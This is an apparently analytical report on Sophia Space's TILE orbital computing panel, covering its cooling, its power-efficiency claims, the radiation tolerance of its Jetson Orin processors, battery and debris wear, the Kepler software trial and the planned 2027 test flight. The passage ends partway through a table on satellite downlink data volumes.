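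The choice of cooling depends on the chips. A tile suits small processors that can work some distance apart. A designer who wants 72 Rubins of 1,800 W each close together has to remove the heat from a small space, usually with a loop of liquid. GAO calls cooling a potentially major engineering challenge for data centers in space, while DeMillo says it is not a concern for his. Both can be right, because the tile keeps its power density low. Cost may not decide the choice, since Forethought puts thermal hardware at only 2 to 5 percent of an orbital data center's total.

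### Does 92 percent of the power go to computing?

DeMillo told Payload that a TILE can use 92 percent of the energy it generates for computing, compared with 66 to 72 percent for systems with active heat pumps. Gaalema and colleagues, listing Sophia Space's key figures, instead compare the 92 percent with roughly 50 to 60 percent for data centers on Earth. Aerospace America, reporting on DeMillo's January talk, said that 92 percent of a data center's power on Earth goes to "HVAC systems and computing," and that the tile reduces this to 8 percent. That makes little sense as written and is probably a garbled version of a statement that the tile uses 92 percent for computing and 8 percent for everything else.

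The range for heat pumps is plausible. A heat pump works like a refrigerator, using electricity to move heat from a cool place to a warmer one, while a pumped loop only circulates liquid. A heat pump that raised heat from 20°C to a radiator at 80°C, at half the theoretical best efficiency, would leave about 71 percent of the power for computing. But many chips can run at 80°C or more, so a satellite often needs no refrigeration. The pumped loops in the table above don't use it, and the tile saves much less power compared with a loop that takes 1 or 2 percent than it does compared with a heat pump.

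On Earth, operators measure the same thing with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a data center uses divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A perfect score is 1. If 92 percent of a tile's power goes to computing, its PUE is 1.09.

The average on Earth is worse. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average PUE of 1.52 among the 644 operators who answered the question, so 66 percent of the power reaches the computers. That average counts a small old site as much as a huge new one. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights the sites by capacity and gets 1.36, or 74 percent.

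Donnellan and colleagues report that new data centers routinely reach a PUE of 1.3 or lower where the design and climate allow, which means at least 77 percent of their power reaches the computing equipment. Almost a quarter of the survey's respondents work in a data center with a PUE below 1.3. Google reported an average of 1.09 across its data centers in 2024, the same figure Sophia Space claims for a tile. The comparison with 50 percent is out of date because it implies a PUE of 2, which was about the survey's average in 2011.

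The tile's own figure is also hard to check, because Sophia Space has not published the power budget behind it. The figure is higher than the 80 percent efficiency that the patent application assumes for the converters alone, so it may leave out conversion losses. Data center operators on Earth do not count losses inside a server's own power supply as overhead, so Sophia Space could fairly leave out some of the tile's conversion losses if it said which ones.

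The satellite that carries a tile also handles some of its overhead. Turyshev's equivalent of PUE for a spacecraft includes the power used for pointing, propulsion and communications. On the 2027 flight, Nova will supply that power, so the figure for the whole spacecraft will be worse than the tile's.

Even if the 92 percent figure is correct, it measures only the share of electricity that reaches the chips. A Jetson Orin does about half as much computing per watt as a B200, so a data center full of B200s would do more work than the Orins for each watt it draws, even at the average PUE of 1.52.

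## Can ordinary AI chips work for years in orbit?

An ordinary AI chip can probably survive five or six years in low Earth orbit, if its operator accepts an occasional wrong answer or restart. Laboratory tests of the Jetson Orin, the processor in the TILE, support this. The evidence for a whole tile is much weaker. Sophia Space does not appear to have published a radiation test of one, and a tile is only 1 cm thick, which leaves little room for the shielding that most estimates assume.

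### Slow damage and sudden errors

Radiation harms electronics in two ways. The slow one is total ionizing dose. Particles passing through a chip leave electric charge in its insulating layers, and the charge builds up over years until transistors leak too much current or stop switching properly. Engineers measure the dose in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram and a krad is 1,000 rads.

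A single-event effect is sudden because one particle causes it. The particle may flip a bit in a number a program is using, so the program gives a wrong answer without warning. Engineers call this silent data corruption. A hit on a control circuit can freeze the whole processor until something restarts it. The most dangerous effect is latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that can burn it out unless the power goes off quickly.

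Most of the particles in low Earth orbit are protons and electrons trapped by Earth's magnetic field. Satellites encounter many of them over the South Atlantic, where the radiation belts come closest to the ground. Cosmic rays add a few heavier particles, which do more damage per hit.

The yearly radiation dose depends on the orbit and the shielding. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Google's Project Suncatcher, estimates about 150 rad a year in a sun-synchronous orbit behind 10 mm of aluminum. *Feasibility of a COTS GPU-Based On-board AI Platform for Robotic Space Missions* (Sewtz and Lampariello, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, calculates 184 rad for a year at 500 km behind the same thickness. Doses are larger in higher orbits. The computer that Bargatin and colleagues designed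 for 1,600 km would receive about 1,000 rad a year, even behind 20 mm of water and aluminum.

### Little room for shielding

A 10 mm aluminum shield would be as thick as an entire tile, and covering one face with it would add 27 kg. In the patent application's design, only the solar cells and two plastic films protect the circuit board on the sunny side. The heat spreader and radiator protect it somewhat more on the dark side. Sophia Space advertises a "radiation tolerant back plate," but particles also arrive from the front.

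Thin shielding lets in many more electrons. A 1-million-electronvolt electron can cross about 2 mm of aluminum, so the first few millimeters make the most difference. In a polar orbit at 600 km, electronics behind 1 mm of aluminum typically receive roughly 1 to 3 krad a year, 7 to 20 times Google's estimate.

Protons are harder to stop than electrons. Sewtz and Lampariello found that 10 mm of aluminum cuts the number of electrons by a factor of about 60,000 but the number of protons by only a factor of four. High-energy protons, which cause many of the single-event effects in low orbits, get through any shield a satellite can reasonably carry. A tile will therefore age much faster than a well-shielded computer, but it should not make far more errors.

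Sophia Space could shield only the processors. Aluminum plates 3 mm thick above and below four AGX Orin modules would weigh about 0.6 kg in total. But the plates would take up 6 mm of the tile's 10 mm thickness, though the metal already behind the chips could serve as part of the lower plate.

### Jetson modules in radiation tests

Engineers test how much radiation a chip can withstand by exposing it to a proton beam or a gamma-ray source, usually cobalt-60. A few minutes or hours of exposure can deliver as much radiation as years in orbit.

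*Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* (Slater, Rutherford and colleagues, 2023) describes using both methods to test whether the Jetson AGX Orin would suit US Space Force missions. The initial results suggest the module works only up to a dose of 19 krad. The researchers expected the parts around the main chip, such as voltage regulators and memory, to be among the weak points.

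A group in Barcelona and at the European Space Agency (ESA) got a better result. In *Mixed Software/Hardware-based Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (2025), Rodriguez-Ferrandez, Kosmidis and colleagues tested Orin and its predecessor, Xavier, at doses of up to 50 krad. Orin reached its limit at 37 to 39 krad with the power on but reached 50 krad with the power off, so a spare that stays off until needed should age more slowly.

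The two groups may have tested different versions of Orin. Sewtz and Lampariello cite a radiation limit of more than 36 krad for the smaller Orin NX, close to the Barcelona result. Sophia Space's choice of version could therefore double the life of a tile.

The table converts these limits into years in orbit. The last column uses the high end of the range for 1 mm of aluminum.

| Hardware, powered on | Limit in tests | Years at 0.15 krad a year (10 mm of aluminum) | Years at 3 krad a year (about 1 mm) |
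|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin (Slater and colleagues) | 19 krad | about 127 | about 6 |
| Jetson Orin (Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues) | 37–39 krad | about 250 | 12–13 |
| Jetson Xavier (Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues) | 22–24 krad | about 150 | 7–8 |
| Google Trillium TPU (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) | no permanent failure up to 15 krad | at least 100 | at least 5 |

Engineers usually want a part to survive about twice the dose they expect, which halves these lifetimes. With that margin and thin shielding, an AGX Orin would last about three years and the Orin tested in Barcelona about six. Each test also covered only a few devices, and some voltage regulators degrade more when the dose arrives slowly, as it does in orbit.

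Companies already sell Orin computers for space, but with thicker walls than Sophia's tiles. Space Daily reported a test of one, the S-A2300, which kept working through a radiation dose of 10 krad. The test delivered 2,815 rad a minute, so the exposure lasted less than four minutes. In simulations, the engineers assumed 5 to 7.5 mm of aluminum around the computer, more than a tile can easily hold.

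Orin also did well against single-event effects. Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues measured its cross section for crashes, the number of crashes divided by the number of protons per square centimeter. It was about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² for Orin and roughly 10⁻⁸ cm² for Xavier. Google's dose of 150 rad a year corresponds to about 1.2 billion protons per square centimeter, so an Orin would crash about once in 12 years and a Xavier about once a month. Cosmic rays would add to both rates. Orin latched up only when hit by heavy ions that deposit a lot of energy, which are rare in low orbits.

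*Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) uses the chip's own fault reports to trace errors in an Orin NX module to particular parts. Earlier tests had mostly treated such modules as black boxes. The study also covers the parts around the main chip, which can make the module fail too.

Storage is one of those parts. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a proton test of four solid-state drives, each connected to a small Jetson computer that kept writing data and reading it back. Western Digital's drives froze a tenth as often as those from two other makers. After a freeze, the engineers had to switch the Jetson off and on again. One of the other makers' drives failed permanently. A tile with excellent processors could still lose its data if its drives were poorly chosen.

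### Google's test of a data center chip

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published the first radiation test of a large data center AI chip. They put a Google AI chip, the Trillium TPU, in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, along with its host server. While the chip ran at full power, they tested its memory and arithmetic and had it run a transformer, the kind of model behind chatbots.

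The memory was the first part to show problems, with irregularities in its stress tests at 2 krad, almost three times the 750 rad that Google expects over a five-year mission. One chip received 15 krad without permanent failure, and every test except the memory tests still ran correctly. In earlier NASA tests, according to Bargatin and colleagues, none of the commercial GPUs failed permanently at doses of up to 6 krad, though some needed resets.

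Wrong answers were much more common than permanent damage. The TPU made about one silent error per 17 rad, or about nine a year at Google's estimated dose. At one query per second, that is roughly one wrong answer in 3 million. Google considers this probably acceptable for inference but says training needs more study, because one undetected error can spread through the rest of a training run.

The memory also produced one error that it could detect but not repair per 44 rad, or about three a year. The TPU crashed once per 5 krad, but the host server's processor crashed once per 450 rad and its memory once per 400 rad. Together, the server's processor and memory would crash it about every 17 months. The figure of one crash in 12 years for Orin is therefore a poor guide to how often a working computer would crash, since a computer includes many other parts.

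These rates are low for one tile but add up in an array. A full data center of 2,500 tiles would have 10,000 processors. If each made as many silent errors as Google's TPU, the array would produce about 240 wrong results a day. The Orin is smaller and may make fewer silent errors, but the Barcelona group's summary of its tests gives only crash rates.

### Commercial processors that have flown

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) sent its Spaceborne Computer, built from ordinary servers, to the International Space Station in August 2017. It used software instead of special hardware to cope with radiation, for example by slowing itself down when conditions were bad. The computer worked for more than a year and a half and returned to Earth in June 2019. Nine of its 20 solid-state drives failed, which is consistent with the differences between drives reported in *Learning in Orbit*. But it flew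 inside a pressurized cabin at about 400 km, behind thicker walls than a tile has, and the crew could help if something went wrong.

Jetson computers now fly on satellites that nobody can visit. Planet, which photographs Earth from orbit, launched its Pelican-2 satellite with a Jetson aboard in January 2025. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Successfully Launches First Tranche of Optical Relay Satellites* (2026) announced the January 11 launch of ten satellites, each weighing about 300 kg and carrying several GPUs and terabytes of storage. Sophia Space began its software trial on Kepler satellites in November, so at least some of their computers were evidently working by then.

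The Belgian startup EDGX launched a computer with a commercial AI chip in March, according to ESA's *Off-the-shelf AI-powered data processing unit successfully launches aboard 16U satellite* (2026). EDGX plans to measure its speed and power use and have it look for radio interference. Sewtz and Lampariello plan to fly a Jetson on a small satellite in 2027 and record its temperatures and radiation faults for one to two years. That flight could be a useful comparison for Sophia Space's test because it will use the same processor family with a different cooling system and probably more shielding.

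Starcloud has flown a much more powerful chip, the Nvidia H100, a data center GPU that can draw up to 700 W. Its first satellite, Starcloud-1, launched with one in November 2025 and by December had trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare and run Google's Gemma model. This showed that an H100 can survive launch and do AI work in orbit. It is weaker evidence that the chip can last for years, because the satellite flew at only about 325 km, where radiation is milder than at 600 km, and its mission was planned to last about 11 months.

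### What protection costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flipped bit and detect most larger errors. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes an eighth more memory. Sewtz and Lampariello favor the industrial version of the AGX Orin because it has this protection, but it is larger and gives off more heat than the Orin NX, their backup choice. At 248 TOPS, it is also about 10 percent slower than the standard AGX Orin. The error correction protects only the main memory, while most of the silent errors in Google's test came from the TPU's logic and the small memories inside the chip.

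A watchdog handles crashes. It is a timer or a simple second processor that restarts the main one if its regular signal stops. In the German design, a radiation-hardened processor first restarts the failed program, then the software around it, and finally the whole Jetson. If radiation has corrupted the stored software, it can copy a clean version from protected memory. The Barcelona group also wrote a program that checks for a stalled GPU without changes to the customer's code. Watchdogs use little computing power, but they cannot detect a wrong answer.

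Running a job twice can catch errors, because the results will disagree, but it halves the computing power available for useful work. Running it three times and taking the majority result also corrects the error, but leaves only a third. In a tile with four AGX Orins, three could run the same job, so 825 TOPS of hardware would do 275 TOPS of useful work. An operator would probably do this only for important jobs, such as steering a spacecraft. For finding ships in pictures, one mistake in millions hardly matters, because the AI model itself makes far more.

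An operator can also switch the processors off over the South Atlantic, as Sewtz and Lampariello propose. This reduces working time by several percent. In a tile, each shutdown would also cool the electronics and heat the solar cells, adding to the wear on both.

No technician can replace a processor that fails permanently in orbit, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extra hardware the simplest solution. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) describes a first 1-megawatt cluster with one spare for every ten working units, plus 5 percent extra capacity to cover small failures. Tiles suit this approach because SOOS can move jobs from a failed tile to a healthy one.

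### Six years for a tile, 30 for a data center

DeMillo said in January that Sophia Space could replace its hardware about every six years to make up for damage from radiation and debris, and that a data center would have a life cycle of 30 years, according to Aerospace America. A data center would therefore go through five generations of tiles, each of which would need to last only about six years.

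An Orin NX could probably survive six years of radiation in orbit behind 1 mm of aluminum, and an AGX Orin behind 2 or 3 mm. Other parts of the tile may wear out sooner.

The battery is the part most obviously at risk of wearing out early. A satellite at 600 km circles Earth about 15 times a day, and in an ordinary orbit it passes through shadow nearly every time, or about 33,000 times in six years. With six Qualcomm cards running, the 100 watt-hour battery in the patent application would drain almost completely on each pass. Lithium-ion cells used that way often last several hundred to 2,000 cycles, which is only a few months in this orbit. To last six years, the tile would have to compute more slowly in shadow or carry a much larger battery. A dawn-dusk orbit at the same height passes through shadow during only about three months of the year, which cuts the number of cycles by about three-quarters.

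Temperature changes also strain the solder that holds the chips to the board, because different materials expand by different amounts. Turyshev uses a standard fatigue formula, which implies that halving the temperature swing lets typical solder survive roughly four times as many cycles. Temperature changes are harder on the tile's solar cells than on its processors, because the cells run near 100°C in sunlight and cool quickly in shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit would help a great deal here too.

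Debris is harder to predict. The expected number of hits rises in proportion to area and time, so an array of 2,500 tiles would take about 2,500 times as many hits as a single tile over the same period. The thin front of a tile would not stop a millimeter-wide particle at orbital speed. But four AGX Orin modules cover only about 3.5 percent of the panel, so most small particles would hit something else and perhaps reduce the tile's solar power. A large piece of debris could destroy many tiles at once.

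Low orbits also contain atomic oxygen, single oxygen atoms that erode plastics such as the Kapton in a tile. In a dawn-dusk orbit, a panel facing the Sun travels edge-first, so its broad faces avoid most of the erosion, but its edges would need a protective coating.

Turyshev assumes that operators will replace processors every three to five years, sooner than Sophia Space plans, and the rest of the spacecraft after 10 to 15 years. A tile's processors can't be replaced separately, because they form one panel with the solar cells and radiator. Replacing 2,500 tiles every six years means launching about 417 a year, or a little over 4 metric tons if each weighs 10 kg. The satellites that carry the tiles would also need replacing at least once over 30 years. Aerospace America's account does not explain how a new tile would replace an old one in the array.

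Even a tile that works perfectly loses value as newer chips appear. Turyshev compares the computing that a machine delivers over its life with what it would deliver if it always had the latest chips and never failed:

share delivered = (1 − e^(−(λ + g)T)) / ((λ + g)T)

Here λ is the yearly failure rate, g is the yearly improvement in computing per watt, and T is the years before replacement. With a failure rate of 2 percent and an improvement of 25 percent a year, the share is about 61 percent for a four-year life and 50 percent for six years. This matters most for a data center that competes with newer machines on the ground. An edge computer can keep finding wildfires with an old chip, but Sophia Space is starting with an old one. Orin went on sale in 2022, so a tile sold in 2028 and replaced after six years would end its life with a 12-year-old processor design.

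## What has been tested, and what will the 2027 flight add?

By early December 2026, Sophia Space had run its software in orbit but did not appear to have published any test results for a TILE, and no TILE had flown. The claim that a thin panel can cool its processors without pumps therefore still rests on calculation. The company could test most of that claim in a vacuum chamber before launch.

### Tests on the ground

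In February the company planned to build its first two TILEs and begin testing them on the ground within the year, Payload reported. DeMillo told SpaceNews that demonstration tiles would go through environmental testing once the designs were complete. Some hardware existed by July, when GeekWire published a company photograph of tiles being assembled in Sophia Space's lab. In November the company said it was moving from ground tests to tests in orbit, according to ServerNews' *Sophia Space запустила на спутниках Kepler ПО для орбитальных вычислений* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by the trade site Datacenter Dynamics. Those ground tests may have involved only software.

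The most useful ground test for a tile would be a thermal vacuum test, and neither Sophia Space nor the trade press appears to have reported one. Engineers would hang the tile in a steel chamber, pump out the air and cool the inner walls with liquid nitrogen to about -180°C. Walls that cold radiate only about 4 W per square meter, so they substitute well for dark space. Lamps or electric heaters would warm the front of the tile as the Sun does. The engineers would then run the processors at full power until the temperatures stopped changing, and repeat the test for the hottest and coldest conditions they expect in orbit.

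A vacuum chamber on Earth cannot remove gravity, which matters only if the panel contains liquid. In a heat pipe or vapor chamber, gravity can help or hinder the liquid's return to the hot end. Graphite conducts heat equally well with or without gravity, so if Sophia Space uses a graphite sheet, a vacuum chamber test would check the cooling almost as well as a flight, for a small fraction of the price. Engineers could also shake the tile as a launch would, then test it again to see whether the joints between the chips and the heat spreader had loosened.

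Private companies often keep test data to themselves, and the tiles may not be finished, so the lack of published results doesn't mean that anything went wrong. The flight unit will probably be tested in a chamber before launch, because Apex's standard service includes fitting the payload to the bus and environmental testing, according to *Apex*, Van Praet's (2026) profile of the manufacturer.

### What the operating system does

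SOOS has to run a tile with nobody on hand to fix it. DeMillo told Payload that SOOS does "basically everything that an IT person would do." It moves jobs away from hot or failed hardware and installs firmware and security updates. Aerospace America reported that in a large array, it would let computing capacity decline gradually as tiles fail, until the company launches replacements.

Software can schedule jobs by temperature without reacting quickly, because a tile heats up slowly. A 10 kg tile that suddenly starts using 240 W warms by less than 2°C in the first minute, so software that checked each tile every few seconds would have time to send the next job to a cooler one. The processor itself can heat up within seconds, but a Jetson slows itself down when it gets too hot, so SOOS mainly has to keep the chips from reaching that point.

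Failures leave less time to respond. When a processor fails, software of this kind usually restarts its job on another one, from the last saved copy of the work if there is one. A tile with four processors would lose a quarter of its capacity when one failed, along with any work that processor had done since the last save. An operator therefore has to choose between saving often, which takes time, and repeating more work after a failure.

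A faulty update can leave a computer unable to start, and nobody can reach it in orbit to repair it by hand. The usual protection is to keep the old version and return to it if the new one fails. ServerNews says that SOOS will rely on triple redundancy, but doesn't explain whether that means three processors doing the same work or three stored copies of the system, which would use almost no computing power.

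### The trial on Kepler's satellites

Sophia Space announced a partnership on April 13 with Kepler Communications, a Canadian company whose satellites relay data for other spacecraft by laser. The companies said the work would test managing many computers and sharing large jobs among several spacecraft, according to SpaceNews' *Sophia and Kepler to marry orbital compute with optical links* (2026). DeMillo called the trial a first step toward shared infrastructure in orbit that would include satellites from Sophia Space and other companies.

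SatNews' *Kepler Commissions First NVIDIA-Powered “Cloud Infrastructure” Across Optical Constellation* (2026) reports that the ten satellites Kepler launched in January carry 40 Jetson Orin modules. They average four per satellite, and Sophia Space plans to put four modules from the same family in a TILE. The trial could therefore show whether SOOS runs in orbit on processors like the tile's about a year before a tile flies.

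On November 18, the company announced the trial and called it the first deployment of SOOS in space (Sophia Space, 2026). According to EconoTimes, the company confirmed that it had installed SOOS on multiple Kepler spacecraft, and it described this as an initial demonstration to support further validation. It did not say which satellites it used or what jobs they ran. The April agreement had mentioned AI weather forecasting and tracking objects in space, but the company did not say it had tried either.

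Payload's report on the trial, as EconoTimes summarizes it, made claims that Sophia Space's announcement did not confirm. It said that SOOS ran on several processors aboard each of two spacecraft and moved between the spacecraft over an optical link. It also said that Sophia Space had a customer and had extended its contract with Kepler.

Moving software between satellites would be a modest but real achievement for a young company. Kepler's links are compatible with a US military standard, from the Space Development Agency, that carries about 2.5 gigabits per second. At that speed, an 8-gigabyte AI model would take about 26 seconds to transfer. The difficult part is stopping a job on one computer and continuing it on another without losing or repeating work. Sophia Space has released no performance results, but it could demonstrate this ability by publishing measurements such as how long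 a transfer took, how many transfers failed and how much computing power SOOS itself used.

The trial probably provides little evidence about managing heat. In April the plan was to run SOOS in an isolated container, according to Payload's *Sophia Space and Kepler Sign Agreement to Demo ODC Tech*. A container keeps a program from interfering with other software on the same computer, which protects Kepler's relay service but usually also limits the program's control of the hardware. Even with full control, SOOS would be managing processors that Kepler's satellites cool without a tile's radiator or thermal break.

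SpaceNews wrote in April that Sophia Space would begin deploying "edge compute nodes" on Kepler satellites in late 2026. These nodes are very unlikely to be TILEs, because Sophia Space can't add hardware to satellites already in orbit, and Kepler doesn't plan to start launching its next group until 2028, according to Via Satellite's *Kepler Launches Service on its New Optical Data Relay Constellation*. The Apex mission is therefore the only TILE flight that Sophia Space has announced for 2027.

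### One tile on a Nova satellite

The flight will carry one tile with four processors, which w.media's *Sophia Space banks US$ 7 million as space compute race heats up* (2026) calls a "4-blade server." Sophia Space has not named the sensors that will supply its images or the customers who will run their own tests. Via Satellite reported that the company has also invited organizations in defense, space, energy and emergency response to take part. Published results from these users would be useful independent evidence, but defense customers seldom publish theirs.

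Users can check the tile's results by downloading some of the original images and analyzing them on an identical computer on Earth. Apex's optional 350-megabit-per-second radio could transmit about 26 gigabytes during a ten-minute pass over a ground station, enough for thousands of images.

Nova, which can carry a 300 kg payload, is a large satellite for one tile that may weigh around 10 kg and makes its own electricity. Apex's smaller bus, Aries, carries up to 150 kg and supplies 175 W, which should be more than enough for a tile. Van Praet lists starting prices of $6 million for Nova and $3.5 million for Aries. Sophia Space may want the extra room for a panel a meter wide, or for sensors and other equipment. It may also be thinking about later products, such as a cluster of about 40 tiles, which would weigh 400 kg at 10 kg each. Design Development Today's *Apex Space Announces Nova Satellite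 Bus Platform* gives Nova a payload range of 200 to 500 kg, so a heavier version might carry a cluster.

At the list price, Nova would cost more than a quarter of the equity Sophia Space had raised by June. Launch would probably add a few million dollars, even on a shared rocket. Sophia Space has not published what it is paying, and Apex may have offered a discount.

Apex has a short but good record. Its first satellite, an Aries, launched in March 2024 and was still working a year later, according to Van Praet. Its payloads included a customer's edge computer, which processed data in orbit for Anduril, a defense company. Nova first flew in July 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Startup Apex Latest to Plan Golden Dome Demo* reported that Apex would pay for a Nova flight in summer 2026 to demonstrate a platform for missile interceptors. If the July flight was that mission, it launched on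 time.

Van Praet cites data showing that fewer than 57 percent of small satellite missions between 2009 and 2016 succeeded. Many of those missions were probably student projects or first attempts, so a commercial bus in 2027 should have much better odds. Still, the bus could fail before the tile produces much data, and Sophia Space has announced no second flight before its trial constellation in 2029.

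### The undisclosed orbit

Sophia Space has not disclosed the launch vehicle or the orbit. Apex designs its satellites to fit SpaceX's Transporter missions, which carry many customers' satellites on one Falcon 9. Most Transporter missions go to sun-synchronous orbits that cross the day side in mid-morning. A tile in one of these orbits would pass through Earth's shadow on nearly every revolution, and its radiator would often face sunlit ground. SpaceX has also sold shared rides to a dawn-dusk orbit, including the Twilight mission that launched Kepler's ten satellites in January.

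The tile would perform best in a dawn-dusk orbit. The mid-morning orbit would be a harder test, and its results would be relevant to more customers, since many Earth observation satellites fly there to photograph the ground in daylight. If a tile stayed cool in that orbit, engineers could be fairly confident that it would stay cool in a dawn-dusk orbit too.

### The schedule

The company had dropped early 2028 from its target before the June announcement. In April, DeMillo told Payload that the first TILE would be in space by the second half of 2027. Alkalai repeated the 2027 date in July, and no later report appears to give a different one.

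The bus should not delay the flight. Van Praet reports that Apex can deliver a bus in as little as six months and launch a full mission in under a year, so a satellite ordered in June 2026 could be ready by mid-2027. The tile is more likely to be late, because it is new and Sophia Space has to finish it some months before launch to give Apex time to attach it and test the two together. The software trial is a good sign for the schedule, since the company planned it for the fall and began it in November.

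The start of sales may already have been delayed. In January the company expected to have products available the following year, according to Aerospace America, but by July Alkalai expected sales to start in 2028. If the flight launches near the end of 2027, the first buyers may have only a few weeks or months of data from orbit.

### Measurements that would test the claims

Sophia Space does not appear to have said what results would count as success. Most of its claims could be tested by measuring temperature, the share of power that reaches the chips, processing speed, and errors, and tracking how each changes over time. A hundred sensors taking one reading per second would produce about 35 megabytes of data a day, which the optional radio could send in about a second.

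**Temperature.** The tile needs sensors near the processors and at the edges of the radiator, because an average would hide hot spots. Calculations put the back of a 259 W tile between about 5 and 34°C in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km. A reading well above 50°C would suggest that the thermal break was hardly working. A short demonstration would show very little, because the tile's temperature would have completed only about a seventh of its total change after five minutes at full power, and nearly all of it after two hours.

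**Power.** DeMillo's figure of 92 percent is easy to check with electrical sensors at the solar cells and processors. If the cells produced 259 W, the processors would receive 238 W at 92 percent but only 207 W at the 80 percent converter efficiency in the patent application, a difference of 31 W that ordinary sensors can detect. The company would also have to say whether it counted the heaters, the network switches and the energy lost in charging the battery. It should report an average over whole orbits, since a figure from the best minute in sunlight would be higher.

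A tile can stay cool by doing less work, so temperature readings are meaningful only alongside a record of how fast the processors ran, for example in images per second over several hours. The Jetson tracks its own clock speed, so the data will exist. Since Sophia Space planned to build two tiles, it could keep one on Earth and run the same jobs on both.

One tile is too small a sample to measure how often its processors crash. Laboratory tests suggest that protons would crash an Orin about once in 12 years. Four of them running for a year would average 0.33 crashes, with a 72 percent chance of none. A year without crashes would be consistent with a true rate as high as 0.75 crashes per processor per year, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 processors would have about 20 crashes a day, compared with two or three at the laboratory rate.

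Kepler's 40 Orins gather this kind of evidence ten times as fast as the TILE flight would, although they probably have thicker walls around them. If Kepler published its crash records, engineers could learn more about the processor from those records than from the flight. The flight could still reveal a serious problem, such as a power converter that fails every week.

Wrong answers should be more common than crashes. Four chips as error-prone as the one Google tested would make about 36 of these silent errors a year. To catch them, the tile would have to keep running jobs whose correct answers the engineers already knew. Spending a tenth of its time on these checks would catch about a tenth of the errors. With a small radiation sensor on the tile, engineers could also estimate the error rate in other orbits.

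Nova should last for years, since Apex's satellites have an operational life of five to seven years, according to Van Praet. A long mission could test Sophia Space's plan to replace tiles about every six years. The first year would provide little evidence about that plan, because the radiation dose would still be far below the limits laboratories found for Orin.

Slower changes might appear within months. Solar cells gradually lose power, and ultraviolet light can darken a white radiator coating, which then absorbs more of any sunlight that reaches it. Engineers would have to correct for the season, because sunlight in orbit is about 7 percent stronger in early January than in early July. Without that correction, the solar cells on a tile launched in summer might seem to improve for the first six months.

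### Running through Earth's shadow

The battery gives the flight another claim to test. A tile that kept drawing 259 W through a 35-minute eclipse would need:

259 W × 35/60 hours = 151 watt-hours

At maximum power, the 100 watt-hour battery in the patent application would run out after 23 minutes. To last through the eclipse, the tile would have to cut its power to about 171 W, two-thirds of the maximum, and the battery would still end up empty. Using only 30 percent of the charge during each eclipse would greatly extend the battery's lifespan, but it would limit the tile to about 51 W, barely enough for one AGX Orin and the supporting electronics.

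A larger battery would not solve the problem, because the tile also has to recharge it. An orbit at 600 km takes about 97 minutes. If 35 of those are in shadow, the solar cells collect about 268 watt-hours in the remaining 62, which averages about 165 W over the whole orbit. A 259 W tile in this orbit can therefore average no more than 64 percent of its rated power. The table compares this with the longest shadows in a dawn-dusk orbit at the same altitude and ignores battery losses.

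| | Ordinary orbit | Dawn-dusk orbit, longest shadows |
|---|---|---|
| Time in shadow per orbit | 35 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Energy needed to run at 259 W in shadow | 151 Wh | 86 Wh |
| Highest average power over an orbit | 165 W | 205 W |

In a dawn-dusk orbit, a 100 watt-hour battery would be just enough while new. The product's battery may be larger or smaller than the one in the application. Prospective customers would want to know how much work a tile does over a full day, and the flight can measure that directly.

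### What one tile cannot show

If a single tile stays cool, that would be good evidence that larger arrays can too, because each tile collects its own sunlight and sheds its own heat. The test might slightly understate how well the tiles cool, since the Nova satellite will probably block part of the radiator's view of space and add some heat. Most of the other problems of a data center appear only with many tiles.

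The tile will fly alone in 2027, so the mission cannot test the optical fibers that will carry data between tiles, or whether their connectors can survive folding, launch and years of temperature changes. The Kepler trial did not test them either, because it used lasers between separate satellites. The 2027 flight will also test SOOS on only four processors, compared with about 160 in a 40-tile cluster and 10,000 in a full data center. Software that works well with four processors can fail with 10,000, for example because they spend too much time exchanging status reports.

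Unfolding is another. A single panel needs no hinges, but 2,500 of them would cover a square about 50 m on a side. The array would have to fold to fit in a rocket, open without jamming and lie flat enough for every panel to face the Sun. An array that large and thin also bends and sways when the satellite turns, which makes it harder to point. Engineers cannot fully test this on the ground because gravity would make the array sag.

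The flight will also provide little information about cost. Engineers will probably build the first tile largely by hand, so its price will not show what mass-produced tiles would cost or how many would fail inspection. If Sophia Space pays Apex's list price, it will spend $6 million on a bus for about 240 W of computing, or $25,000 per watt, excluding the tile and the launch. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a data center would have to spread the cost of each satellite over far more tiles.

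## Who needs a computer close to a satellite's sensors?

A computer in orbit is most useful to operators whose sensors collect more data than they can send to the ground, or who need an answer before their satellite next passes a ground station. Some of these operators already fly AI chips. The evidence that they will pay for a separate panel like the TILE is weaker, because a satellite maker can buy the same Nvidia processors and install them inside the satellite.

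### Thirteen passes for one terabyte

Suppose a satellite's camera collects 1 terabyte a day and its radio sends 1 gigabit per second, almost three times as fast as the optional radio on Nova. In a ten-minute pass over a ground station, the radio can send:

1 gigabit per second × 600 seconds = 600 gigabits = 75 gigabytes

Sending the full terabyte takes about 13 passes. The satellite circles Earth about 15 times a day, but Earth turns beneath it, so a station at middle latitudes may be able to contact it only four to six times. Five passes carry 375 GB, and the other 625 GB accumulates on board. A station near a pole can contact a polar-orbiting satellite on almost every orbit, which would be just about enough if every pass lasted ten minutes.

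An onboard computer can reduce the amount of data the satellite has to send. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that clouds hide 55 percent of the land the camera photographs, which is about average, and that the satellite finds 10,000 ships a day.

| What the satellite sends | Data per day | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture | 1,000 GB | 2 hours 13 minutes (about 13 passes) |
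| Only the cloud-free part | 450 GB | 1 hour (6 passes) |
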